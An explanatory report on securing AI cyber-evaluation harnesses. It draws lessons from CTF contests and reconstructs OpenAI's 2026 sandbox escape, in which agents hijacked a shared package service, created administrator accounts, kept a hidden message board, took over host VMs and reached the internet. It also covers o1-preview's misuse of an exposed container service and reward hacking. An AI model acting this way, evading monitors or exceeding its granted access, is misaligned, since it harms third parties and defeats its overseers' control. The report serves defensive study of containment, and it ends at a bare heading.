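# Testing the test environment: auditing AI evaluation harnesses before running cyber capability tests

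## What is an evaluation harness, and why would a model attack it?

A cyber capability test measures how well an AI model can break into computer systems. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests before releasing a model, to learn what it can do and which safeguards it needs. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run them as outside testers. The evaluation harness is everything used to run and score the test: the written task, the isolated computer on which the model acts, the systems it attacks, the services that support them, the program that marks the answer, and the logs and monitors.

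A cyber test measures how well a model can find weaknesses in networked computers, and the harness is itself made of networked computers. Testers therefore can't assume that the model will leave the harness alone, as they can in a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed tests in which models had acted on real systems outside the exercise.

### One task from prompt to score

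Many of these tests are capture the flag (CTF) exercises, a format from hacking contests. The organiser hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and the player wins by retrieving it. OpenAI (2024) tested its o1 models on more than a hundred such tasks, from high-school to professional level, and described the results in the models' system card, a developer's published account of how it tested a model. In a typical web task, the flag sits on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that runs a flawed program, and the model has to exploit the flaw to reach it.

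The task starts with a prompt. One example in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) opens with "You are trying to obtain a flag in a capture the flag challenge", then gives the model one file and the target's network address. An easier version adds a hint about where the weakness lies. The researchers used the version without the hint because it better shows what a model can do unaided. Both versions state a goal without stating any limits.

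The model acts in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but usually runs elsewhere. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (AISI, 2025) explains that Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, sits outside the sandbox and sends in each command the model requests. AISI distinguishes three things a sandbox can restrict: the model's tools, its access to the host machine, and its access to the network. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), Al-Kaswan and Vízner gave their models an attacker's machine with terminal tools, optional web search, and a private network link to the target.

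Supporting services are easy to overlook. A model often has to install software partway through a task, but a sealed sandbox cannot fetch it from the public internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual compromise, in which an internal service supplies software packages so that the sandboxes don't have to contact public sources directly. Many sandboxes shared this service, which was as much a part of the harness as the target was.

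From here the model works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. OpenAI allowed its o1 models up to 60 rounds of tool use in each attempt and 12 attempts at each task. Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial" and calls its complete record, including the model's reasoning and every tool call, a "transcript".

Finally, the model submits a flag, and the scorer, which is a program or another model, decides whether it passed. In the test environment behind *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), the scorer compares the submission with the true flag, and the model may try again after a wrong answer. Al-Kaswan and Vízner also wanted to give partial credit, so their automated scorer summarises the log and judges which intermediate checkpoints the model reached. Comparing the submitted flag with the true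 one leaves little room for dispute, but it doesn't show how the model obtained the flag.

### Why testers switch off the safeguards

Anthropic releases its models with classifiers, separate programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited cyber activity as it happens, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If the classifiers are running during a test, a low score could mean a weak model or an effective filter, and the tester could not tell which. OpenAI (2026) therefore leaves such classifiers out when estimating the most a model can do. For the same reason, AISI, as a trusted tester, can have the developers' filters disabled.

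"Reduced safeguards" covers several configurations. The o1 models that OpenAI called "pre-mitigation" lacked the extra safety training of the released versions. The Claude models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents had kept their safety training and lacked only the classifiers and the usual monitoring. The effect of removing safeguards also varies. In 2024 the final, safety-trained o1-preview scored about as well on CTF tasks as the pre-mitigation version, so the training had suppressed little of its hacking ability. Even with safeguards removed, test results give only a lower bound on risk. OpenAI (2024) treated its results this way in the December 2024 edition of the o1 system card, since better prompting or longer runs might reveal more capability.

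In ordinary use, a harmful command has to get past the model's training, the filters and the monitoring before it reaches anyone. When a test removes some of these layers, the sandbox has to stop what they would have stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that testing without release safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A month later, Anthropic conceded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

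After its own 2026 incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. The figure is OpenAI's own, produced after the incident for one benchmark, and "can" suggests a favourable case. Even if the effect were much smaller, a sandbox used to test the model without those layers would have to contain a noticeably less restrained model than the one the public uses.

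### The o1-preview case

OpenAI published an early example in September 2024, involving the pre-mitigation version of o1-preview. The model is now several generations old, and OpenAI rated its cyber risk as low. The model's task was to exploit a vulnerability in software on a remote target. The target was supposed to run in a container, a lightweight isolated environment that shares its host machine's operating system, but a bug in the harness stopped it from starting.

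The model could not connect to the target and searched the test network for the cause. It found the service that manages containers on the host machine, which was accessible because of a misconfiguration. After briefly trying and failing to repair the target, it used this service to obtain the flag without exploiting the vulnerability that the task was about.

OpenAI added that its infrastructure had remained secure as designed, and that this security did not depend on the isolation between container and host or on the virtual machine boundary. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, the kind of troubleshooting it expects of a model. It also saw elements of instrumental convergence in the behaviour, meaning the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same useful means, such as access and resources.

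Those two readings are compatible. A human administrator faced with a dead target would also have looked around the network and tried to restart things, and the setting is enough to explain the episode without a hostile motive. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that a model that can write and run code can solve a task in many ways its designer never intended. In a cyber test, the task is to break in. According to Anthropic, cyber tests also favour persistence and creativity in probing the surroundings, and testers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour can appear. When the target is dead, the model has no permitted way to reach the flag.

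Later models have behaved similarly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes a cyber task that a misconfiguration had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. It did no damage, though AISI thought the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that it had not seen such behaviour with o1, the successor to o1-preview. But OpenAI had also updated its testing method by then, so the difference may have come from the harness rather than the model.

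### Two kinds of failure

The scope of a test is the set of systems and actions it permits. A containment failure occurs when the tested model affects systems outside that scope. A measurement failure occurs when the score does not reflect the ability the testers set out to measure. The o1-preview case raises questions about both kinds of failure.

The first issue is containment. The management service was part of the harness, not the target, so the model had left the exercise in any ordinary sense, even though OpenAI's other barriers held. Nobody had told the model to leave the service alone, but that affects only whether the model misbehaved, not whether the sandbox kept it where the testers wanted it.

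A scorer that only compares text would accept the flag and credit the model with exploiting a vulnerability it never touched. OpenAI classed the episode as reward hacking, which means earning a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The same fault can also make a score too low. A model that reported that the target was down and stopped would get zero because of a bug it didn't cause.

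Unplanned solutions do not always spoil a score. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen, such as a simple programming technique where the task seemed to demand an advanced one, but they still defeated the target. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. At the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, they found models looking up published solutions to CTF tasks on the internet, which inflates a score but harms nobody. Conversely, a model that strayed onto a real company's network and found no flag there could do harm, but its failing score would be accurate.

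### Three routes out of scope

A model can go outside the scope of its test by breaking a barrier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day (a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it) in the service that supplied software packages.

A model can also use access that someone left open by mistake, as o1-preview did. The Claude models in the 2026 incidents had internet access that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about, and they were told in the prompt that they had none.

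A model can also misuse access that the testers granted. AISI had connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. Some of them used that connection to target real people and organisations, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that none tried to break out of the sandbox.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Patches and stronger isolation help against a model that breaks barriers, but do nothing about a connection that the testers provided. Deliberately granted access calls for narrower permissions and closer monitoring. A mistaken opening shows up only through testing the actual environment, because the people who documented the intended configuration believe it is in force. A single harness can have more than one of these weaknesses. Two months before the July break-out, agents in OpenAI's research environment were already leaving messages for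 one another on the package service without exploiting any vulnerability, using credentials that OpenAI had given them for fetching software.

### Before, during and after a run

In a pre-run audit, people check the harness and try to defeat it before the test begins. Monitoring takes place while the model is working and can stop it. The monitor that Anthropic built after its incidents blocks a suspect action before it executes, ends the task and alerts a human. In a review, people or software go through the transcripts and network logs after the run. This can correct a score or reveal an incident, but only after the model has acted.

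An audit of the o1-preview harness could have found the exposed management service, but it might have missed the failed target. OpenAI had required a working environment when it selected its tasks, but a target that works at selection can still fail during the attempt. A monitor could have halted the run once the model turned to the host machine, and a reviewer could have refused to count the flag as a solution.

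Transcript review can also miss incidents. CAISI warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent behaviour, and recommends using AI tools to help read transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic used such a tool on about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation itself, and learned of its own incident when general security monitoring picked up odd network traffic.

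### How strong must the sandbox be?

How strong a sandbox needs to be depends on how good the model is at hacking, which is what the test is meant to measure. Anthropic wrote that safety testing comes before a model's release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". AISI had noted in 2025 that more capable models need more secure sandboxes and that a model's proficiency is hard to predict.

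Testers can extrapolate from the previous model, but the estimate becomes outdated. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A model's skill also depends on how it is run. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026) found that the ability to escape grows with the computing budget of a run as well as with the size of the model.

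If testers built the strongest possible sandbox for every test, they wouldn't have to guess how strong each one needs to be. But without giving the model software packages or a network, they can't see what a well-equipped attacker would do with it. OpenAI says its controls before the incident balanced security and utility, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

A low score on an earlier test is also weak reassurance. The final version of o1-preview solved none of OpenAI's college-level tasks, but the pre-mitigation version, which was about as capable, still found the exposed service and used it. Using an opening left by mistake takes far less skill than breaking through a barrier, so a tester who decides how secure the sandbox must be from the model's exploitation scores will underestimate what the model can do with such an opening.

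## How do hacking contests protect the game from its players?

Contest organisers have long built games for skilled hackers and, like the builders of AI evaluations, must decide how secure to make a game before they know what its players can do. In *Organizing Large Scale Hacking Competitions* (2010), Childers, Boe and colleagues describe running iCTF, an international student contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They remark that it would be ironic if a contest in adversarial thinking relied on its players' good behaviour for its scoring.

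CTF contests take two main forms. In a challenge-based contest, players solve separate puzzles and do not interact. In an attack-defence contest, every team runs the same set of vulnerable programs, called services, and tries to steal its rivals' flags while keeping its own services working. Teams may attack their rivals' services but not the scoring system that connects to them.

### Attacks on the game

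In the 2009 iCTF, 56 teams competed to take over simulated internet users and move money out of their accounts at a fictional bank. Money made up a quarter of the final score. The organisers had planted flaws only in the users' browsers, but one team noticed that the bank did not check transfer amounts properly, so any team could drain a rival's account. The organisers learned of the flaw from that team and patched the bank during play. According to Childers and colleagues, the team could have caused havoc throughout the scoring system.

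In 2016, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for fully automated hacking systems. Each team's services all ran on one host. Price, Zhivich and colleagues report in *House Rules* (2018) that one team's attack programs kept running after they had scored, using up processor time on the victim's host. This could slow the victim's other services and lower the victim's score. The organisers had capped the number of attacks to prevent flooding, but this tactic worked within the cap. They never measured its effect on the scores. They thought they had probably encouraged it by scoring services partly on elapsed time, a measure they now advise other organisers to avoid, mainly because it is hard to reproduce.

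Players can also overload the contest system. Order of the Overflow, which ran the 2020 contest at the annual hacker convention DEF CON, had in earlier years cut off teams that sent too many requests per second, according to its *DC 28 CTF Postmortem*.

Player accounts are another target. In January 2020, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published a record of a flaw in CTFd, a program for hosting contests. CTFd did not check usernames properly at registration, so an attacker could take over any account whose username they knew if the site had email enabled. NVD's *CVE-2020-7245* lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.2 as affected, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2020-7245* (2020) links to the release notes for version 2.2.3. Neither record mentions a contest in which a player used the flaw.

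These cases are better evidence that players could cheat than that they did. The 2009 team reported what it found, and the 2016 tactic arguably broke no rule. *Ten Years of iCTF* (Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, 2014), written after 11 contests, describes many precautions against players who tamper with the game but names no team that did so. That could mean that most players are honest, that the precautions worked, or that some tampering went unnoticed.

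### The usual defences

The easiest defence is a rule against attacking the contest's own infrastructure. US Cyber Games' *Season VI, US Cyber Open CTFs* forbids attacks on the scoreboard, the core infrastructure and, unless a task allows it, the challenge servers. RabaCTF, a volunteer-run attack-defence contest, goes further and names the VPN (the private network that players connect through), the router, the cloud provider, the chat server and the organisers' own tools. Such a list protects only what the organisers remembered to include. CEROC's *CPTC Rules*, written for a penetration-testing competition, instead permit offensive activity only against the target infrastructure, so anything the organisers forgot to mention is automatically out of bounds.

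Some rules also tell players what to do if they find a flaw. Under GCU CSET's *Competition Rules*, from a university contest, players who exploit a weakness in the infrastructure face immediate disqualification, and those who find one must report it at once. The 2009 iCTF team did this with the bank.

Organisers also separate the players from one another. For the 2008 iCTF, Childers and colleagues used 160 virtual machines to build 39 identical copies of a small network, one for each team. Each copy contained a firewall that players were meant to defeat. A second set of firewall rules, on host machines that the players could not reach, confined each team's traffic to its own copy. Players could therefore break the first firewall as part of the puzzle without weakening the barrier that protected the game. To save hardware, the organisers used lightweight virtualisation, in which all the virtual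 machines on a host shared one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in that kernel could have undone the separation.

Isolation also protected an uninvolved company that year. The organisers had named their fictional terrorist group Softerror.com without checking whether the name was taken. During the contest, a team emailed to ask whether it was supposed to attack the real www.softerror.com, a harmless business's website. No attack reached the company because all contest traffic stayed inside a VPN whose addresses did not lead to the public internet.

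The scoring also needs protection. In the later iCTF design that Vigna and colleagues describe, a central database holds the state of the game, and players cannot access it directly. A program called the scorebot visits every team's services to plant new flags and check that everything still works. A team that could recognise the scorebot could respond correctly to it and block everyone else. To prevent this, the organisers make the scorebot's connections appear to come from constantly changing teams, mix in harmless traffic and vary the timing. They also store several flags in each service without revealing which one currently counts.

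The same design records every change to a score as a separate entry, with a reason, and never overwrites an earlier one. In 2009 the scoring software had several database errors, but the organisers could work out the correct totals afterwards because they had logged every transaction. In 2008 they had used untested scoring tools, which failed. About ten organisers had to judge exploits by email, and the messages soon overwhelmed them.

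Organisers can catch some of these faults by playing the game themselves first. The iCTF organisers recommend attacking each service before the contest to confirm that its planted flaw is exploitable. An earlier DEF CON team assembled the whole contest, including its firewall rules, the day before play, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Finals* (2017).

Order of the Overflow, which organised the DEF CON contest, found that testing once is not enough. In 2018, a team captain told the organisers that his team had been exploiting a service for about 45 minutes and receiving flags full of zeroes. They added an automatic check for outdated flags the following year, and in 2020 they wrongly believed that this check covered every service. One service worked in the third session of play, but a configuration change merged before the fourth stopped new flags from reaching the right machines.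 Teams that broke into the service got worthless flags for hours. When the first complaint came in, the organisers mistook the fault for intended behaviour. They concluded that the game needs a component dedicated solely to detecting outdated flags, and that organisers must repeatedly verify that it works.

Disqualification is the last resort, and organisers can get it wrong. During the same contest, a rival accused the team Tea Deliverers of disguising the code in a patch, which the rules of that task forbade. The organisers agreed after a superficial look and disconnected the team for about six minutes, roughly one scoring period. After the game, the organisers learned that the team had only compressed the file with a common tool. They apologised and said they should have asked the team first.

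### Google's bounty on its own contest system

Google offered outsiders money to break kCTF, its infrastructure for hacking contests, rather than wait for players to find the holes. kCTF runs each task in a container and manages these with Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing containers. Inside each container, a sandbox confines the player.

Google's *kCTF VRP Setup* describes two breaches. A player who escaped the inner sandbox could solve a task in a way its author had not intended, and one who broke the isolation between containers could read the flags of other tasks. Either breach would make the contest score an unreliable measure of skill.

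To test for both, Google set up a demonstration system with two secret flags. The first was just outside the inner sandbox of the only task that outsiders could connect to. The second was in another task that accepted no connections, so an attacker could reach it only by escaping from the first task and then breaking the isolation between containers. Google changed the flags frequently and put a timestamp in each one, so a flag with a recent timestamp was good evidence of a real break-in.

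Google's programme opened in May 2020 with a top reward of $10,000, according to PortSwigger's *Rewards of up to $10,000 on offer to ethical hackers*. Google raised the maximum to about $50,000 in 2021, $91,000 in February 2022 and $133,000 that August. Vela, in *Roses are red, Violets are blue Giving leets more sweets* (2022), explained that Google had to match researchers' expectations to get their attention. By June 2023 the programme had paid out $1.8 million.

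When Google announced one of these increases, it said that every flag so far had come from a container breakout through a Linux kernel flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Boosts Bug Bounty Rewards for Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. Containers share a kernel, so an attacker who controls it can bypass the isolation between them. In the year to June 2023, 60% of submissions exploited one kernel component, io_uring, which speeds up input and output, as did every submission that got past Google's experimental protections. Google announced in *Learnings from kCTF VRP's 42 Linux kernel exploits submissions* (2023) that it would limit io_uring's use across its products because it considered the component safe only for trusted software.

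An ordinary audit might have found one of these bugs and led to one patch. Years of paid attempts showed Google that the flaws clustered in a component most programs can do without, and that removing it would eliminate much of the danger. But Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) still describe the kernel's memory-safety flaws as persistent despite extensive hardening. For AI testers who rely on containers, kCTF is a warning that a correctly configured container can still fail.

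The results don't show that the other layers are secure, because researchers attack where they expect to succeed. The absence of breakouts through Kubernetes may only mean that the kernel was the easier or more familiar route. Google was also paying for attacks on its own hardened setup, so nobody was looking for mistakes in other people's setups, such as the exposed management service that o1-preview found in OpenAI's harness.

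On 14 June 2023, Google moved kernel flaws to a new programme, kernelCTF, and returned kCTF to its original reward amounts for everything else. The early kernelCTF rules offered separate targets, including a recent long-term version of Linux and a version with Google's experimental protections. An exploit against the long-term version earned $21,337, and bonuses, including one for working at least 90% of the time and another for using a zero-day, could raise that to $71,337. The maximum for a submission that succeeded against several targets stayed at $133,337. A related programme, kvmCTF, offers up to $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine, according to SecurityWeek. The larger reward fits the common view that virtual machines are harder to escape than containers, though it also reflects how much Google wants to learn about such an escape.

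Paying for zero-days creates its own risk, because whoever collects them holds a stock of working attacks. Google therefore asks a researcher who has found an unpatched flaw to submit only the captured flag and a digital fingerprint of the exploit. The fingerprint proves who had the exploit first without revealing how it works. The researcher reports the flaw to the kernel's maintainers and, once a patch exists, sends Google the details. Google pays only after the researcher has published the exploit, so that others can learn from it.

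### A contest between machines

The Cyber Grand Challenge is the closest precedent for AI testing, because its players were machines. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, more than 100 teams entered, and seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, where they competed for a first prize of $2 million. Over 96 rounds, each system received programs it had never seen, looked for flaws, wrote attacks on its rivals' copies and repaired its own, without human help. The organisers had to run all the code that these machines, built to break software, had written.

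The organizers began by shrinking the operating system. A program uses system calls to ask the kernel to do things for it, such as sending data, and a hostile program can try to attack the kernel through any of these calls. Modern systems have hundreds of them, but DECREE, the system that DARPA commissioned for the contest, had seven. DECREE was deliberately less useful for general computing, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is DECREE?* (2016). DARPA also described it as incompatible with any other software in the world, so an attack on a contest program could not readily be used elsewhere.

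The organisers then kept the players apart. Each team had its own physical hosts, and no machine connected directly to a rival's. A system handed its attack to the organisers' infrastructure, which launched it on the team's behalf. The final took place on a raised stage so spectators could see that no extra network cables ran to the machines. A robot carried discs of results out across the air gap, and nothing came back in. Once play began, the designers could not even restart a service. *CGC Monitor*, Forensic Focus' transcript of a 2018 talk by organisers Michael Thompson and Timothy Vidas, describes all these measures.

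DARPA also prepared for its isolation to fail. The *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) lists a crash caused by hostile machine input among the events in its contingency plan, alongside power cuts and coolant leaks. DARPA refused to name an official kernel for the final and reserved the right to patch the system up to and during play. But Vidas recalled committing to kernel versions months in advance, partly for fear that somebody would plant a flaw in the open-source code after DARPA announced the contest. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and it is unclear how current the kernel was during the final.

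The organisers also vetted everything the machines submitted by running it in a simulated copy of the contest, separate from the hardware that produced the scores, and watching for signs that a submission was taking over the operating system. Intel's *Simics Software Automates Cyber Grand Challenge Validation* lists four signs: abnormal jumps within the kernel's code, changes to the kernel's memory maps, changes to user privileges, and kernel code running when there was no reason for it to run. Because the monitor ran outside the simulated machines, a submission that took over one of them could not easily switch the monitor off. The vetting involved many thousands of runs, far more than human judges could have followed.

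The organisers found no attempt to subvert the infrastructure, but the monitor was designed to detect attacks on the operating system. A program that wasted a rival's processor time without attacking the kernel would not have triggered any of its four alarms.

The organisers' preparations for scoring had similar limits. Before the qualifying round, they looked for ways to win without doing what the contest was meant to reward, and considered teams that only attacked, only defended or did nothing. They also worried that one team might enter under several names and have its decoys launch attacks that the main team already knew how to block. They changed the formula so that a repaired program earned nothing unless it stopped at least one attack written by the task's author.

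The teams found other gaps. The organisers had padded small programs with useless data and computation so that a modest repair would not look disproportionately slow or large. During the test phase, teams discovered that they could strip out the padding and use the freed space and computation for general-purpose defences, although the organisers had wanted them to fix the specific flaw. One system sometimes guessed at secret data instead of finding a way to read it, and once guessed correctly. Thompson found in *Reverse Engineering in Reverse* that half of the successful exploits did not work as the programs' authors had intended. Many of those were probably genuine discoveries of accidental flaws, a skill the contest wanted to reward, but the organisers had to replay the attacks to tell what the machines had exploited.

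DARPA also rehearsed before the final. Each finalist had to pass three trials against a simulated opponent, and DARPA's *Event FAQ* confirms that these trials ran on the real infrastructure. They exposed an error in the performance figures that the system reported to players, and the organisers corrected it. A rehearsal on a stand-in system might have missed the error.

DARPA kept some safeguards secret because, according to its *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014), disclosure could make them ineffective. Keeping a safeguard secret from players during a contest is easier to defend than keeping it from reviewers a year later. In *Re* (2017), a mailing-list post, Stortz complained that DARPA had not released the final's kernel or its scoring code, which prevented much outside analysis.

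### What carries over to AI tests

Much of contest security depends on deterrence. Teams register under their own names and want to be invited back. DARPA's rules threatened cheats with disqualification and "further actions as appropriate under Federal law". A tester can stop a model's run or throw out its score, but no penalty is known to deter a model the way the threat of a ban deters a person. The tester usually starts the next attempt with a fresh copy of the same model.

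The clean result of the Cyber Grand Challenge is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Although its machines couldn't be deterred, their builders could, because they knew the rules, had millions of dollars to lose and decided what kinds of attack the machines would try. The developer of a language model doesn't choose the model's methods in that way.

Contests also depend on players to report problems. Players told the organisers about the faulty bank in 2009, the flags full of zeroes in 2018 and the doubtful target in 2008. In each case the organisers had missed the problem, and the players knew whom to tell. A model in an automated test often has nobody to tell. Testers could give the model a way to report a broken task or an uncertain target, and not count such a report as a failure. Receiving a report takes little effort, though testers should not rely on the model to make one.

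Contest rules are partly transferable to tests of AI models. A prompt that names the permitted targets and forbids all others removes one excuse for straying and gives reviewers a standard for judging the transcript. But human players also rely on judgment that isn't in the written rules. The team that asked about softerror.com had been told to attack a company of that name, and hesitated because it understood that a game shouldn't harm a real business. A tester can't assume that a model would hesitate too, so the network has to block such an attack even when the prompt forbids it.

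Rare events matter more at a larger scale. The 2009 iCTF had about 800 players and lasted nine hours. Behaviour that appears once in 10,000 attempts would probably never show up in a contest of that size, but would appear about 14 times in the 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic searched. Organisers can supervise a few dozen teams by watching the room and taking questions from team captains. For thousands of runs, automated vetting like DARPA's, in which software inspects every submission, works better.

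DARPA also knew more about its players' skill than testers know about a new model's. It had seen its finalists compete in a qualifying round, visited their sites and put them through trials before the final. It still built the contest on the assumption that players might attack the kernel, rather than basing its defences on the skill it expected.

The technical defences transfer most easily because they work the same way on a model as on a student. A firewall outside the sandbox, for example, will stop traffic from either. Testers can also give each run its own machine, keep the scorer and its records out of the model's reach, and repeat their checks after every configuration change. Paying outsiders to attack the harness could work too, as long as they attack the actual deployment, including its supporting services, and not just the underlying container software.

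The small operating system is the hardest part to copy. DARPA could strip DECREE down to seven system calls because it wrote the targets as well as the rules, and it wanted to compare automated systems. Developers testing an AI model want to know what it could do to the software that companies and governments run. That software needs a full operating system, which has hundreds of system calls and the kernel flaws that Google paid $1.8 million to learn about. Testers can put those targets on separate machines and keep the model's workspace much smaller, as long as it holds the tools that a real attacker would use.

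## What happened when OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running the hacking benchmark ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards. Copies of two of them escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

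The problems began in the spring. OpenAI's staff noticed some of them in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time they had reason to audit the whole environment. Investigators later reconstructed most of the sequence from logs, so this account often includes events that no one at OpenAI knew about at the time.

### The intended design

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with a command line, programming tools and a way to install software. Controls outside the container restricted network access more tightly for some tasks than for others. In some tasks, the models could read web pages through a central cache, but ExploitGym had no direct internet access. When OpenAI first disclosed the incident, it called the environment "highly isolated" and said the models could use the network only to install packages through an internal service.

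That service was Artifactory, a program made by the company JFrog, which OpenAI hosted itself. OpenAI gave many runs the same credential for it.

The package service was part of the security boundary because it could do two things that OpenAI did not want the containers to do. It could reach the internet, because it had to download packages, and it could hold files that other sandboxes could see. An agent (a running copy of a model, equipped with tools) that could make the service send a request of the agent's choice had internet access, and one that could make it store text could leave a message for another run.

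Artifactory was a poor fit for that role. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR with the safety group Redwood Research, notes that the program isn't explicitly designed to keep its users apart. Agents could see what others were installing before any of them tried to communicate. The shared credential made matters worse, because every run that held it could exploit any weakness in its permissions.

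OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. That may well be true of the container and its network rules. A tester who tried to open a public website from inside the container would have been blocked and could have recorded a pass. To find the problem, the tester would have had to list every system the sandbox could reach, and then check what each of those systems could reach.

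### Warnings in May and June

According to OpenAI's reconstruction, an agent first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break into the package service to reach the documents, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, an agent in another run left a note on the service asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing. Other agents soon found such notes and began adding their own.

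As in the o1-preview case, a broken task had led a model to explore its network. This time it happened during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. But the training runs used the same kind of container and the same package service as the cyber tests, so they were already exposing weaknesses in the test harness. Someone auditing only the cyber tests would have missed those weaknesses.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access, the two failures that would matter in July. Many other training runs shared the service this agent had used, so the obvious next question was whether agents in those runs could do the same. Nearly six weeks later, the people leading OpenAI's incident response still did not know about the message board.

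On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited another flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential, then created administrator accounts for themselves. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network for open services. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

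This is the hardest decision in the sequence to defend, because the responders had established that the agents were misusing a supporting service, which was not one of their targets. The alert alone could have meant that the test was working, since scanning a network is normal in a hacking test. If the responders had then checked who held administrator rights on the service, they could have found the accounts from the previous evening. OpenAI would have lost some test results by stopping the run. On 29 June, agents began running their own code on the service, and they kept their access until it failed on 4 July.

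### The repair of 5 and 6 July

OpenAI discovered the compromise because the agents had overloaded the service, which went down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorised account, add-ons that could run commands, and altered settings. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the route to administrator rights, restricted the requests agents could make, reported the flaw to JFrog and started a fresh copy of the service. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

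This repaired the known flaw quickly and fairly thoroughly. It addressed how the agents had become administrators, but not what an ordinary user of the service could still do, because the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. According to OpenAI, the rebuild erased the board only as a side effect.

Agents had never needed administrator rights to leave messages. METR found that in July they could do it with the minimal permissions required to install packages, so closing the route to administrator rights still let agents leave messages. Anyone who knew about the board could have checked the new service in minutes by writing a harmless file from one sandbox and looking for it from another.

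OpenAI's timeline also lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. These failures did not prove that the fix had worked, and agents would soon be making far more attempts.

The research model was also a problem, because OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the model and found that infrastructure probing had become more common as training went on. In some tasks the probing had earned a reward, which made the model more likely to do it again. Wiping the service removed the agents' notes, but the model kept whatever habits it had learned. An audit before the restart would have needed to cover the model's training history as well as the servers.

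The test itself had not changed either. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI was also giving some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its public products allow. Impossible tasks and plenty of time had led to the trouble in May. In July, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

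OpenAI's two accounts of the incident, both published on 26 August, differ on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post says "should have". "Should" seems right at least for 27 June, when the run continued after responders had correctly described the problem. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

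### A new route out

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached a public website about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July. The flaw was new but, like the one in May, it let an agent get the service to contact the internet on its behalf. Later on 8 July, agents set up a new message board.

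On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine hosting their containers. One of them tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the package service. The controls could not stop this request because the service had permission to connect.

OpenAI detected none of this until 19 July, although the package service's storage contained plenty of evidence. The area that agents used for messages held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR took a first look at the entries that weren't messages and judged that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. Most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on cyber tasks. Comparing the packages that the tests needed with what the service was fetching would have shown that something was badly wrong.

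### The intrusion and its discovery

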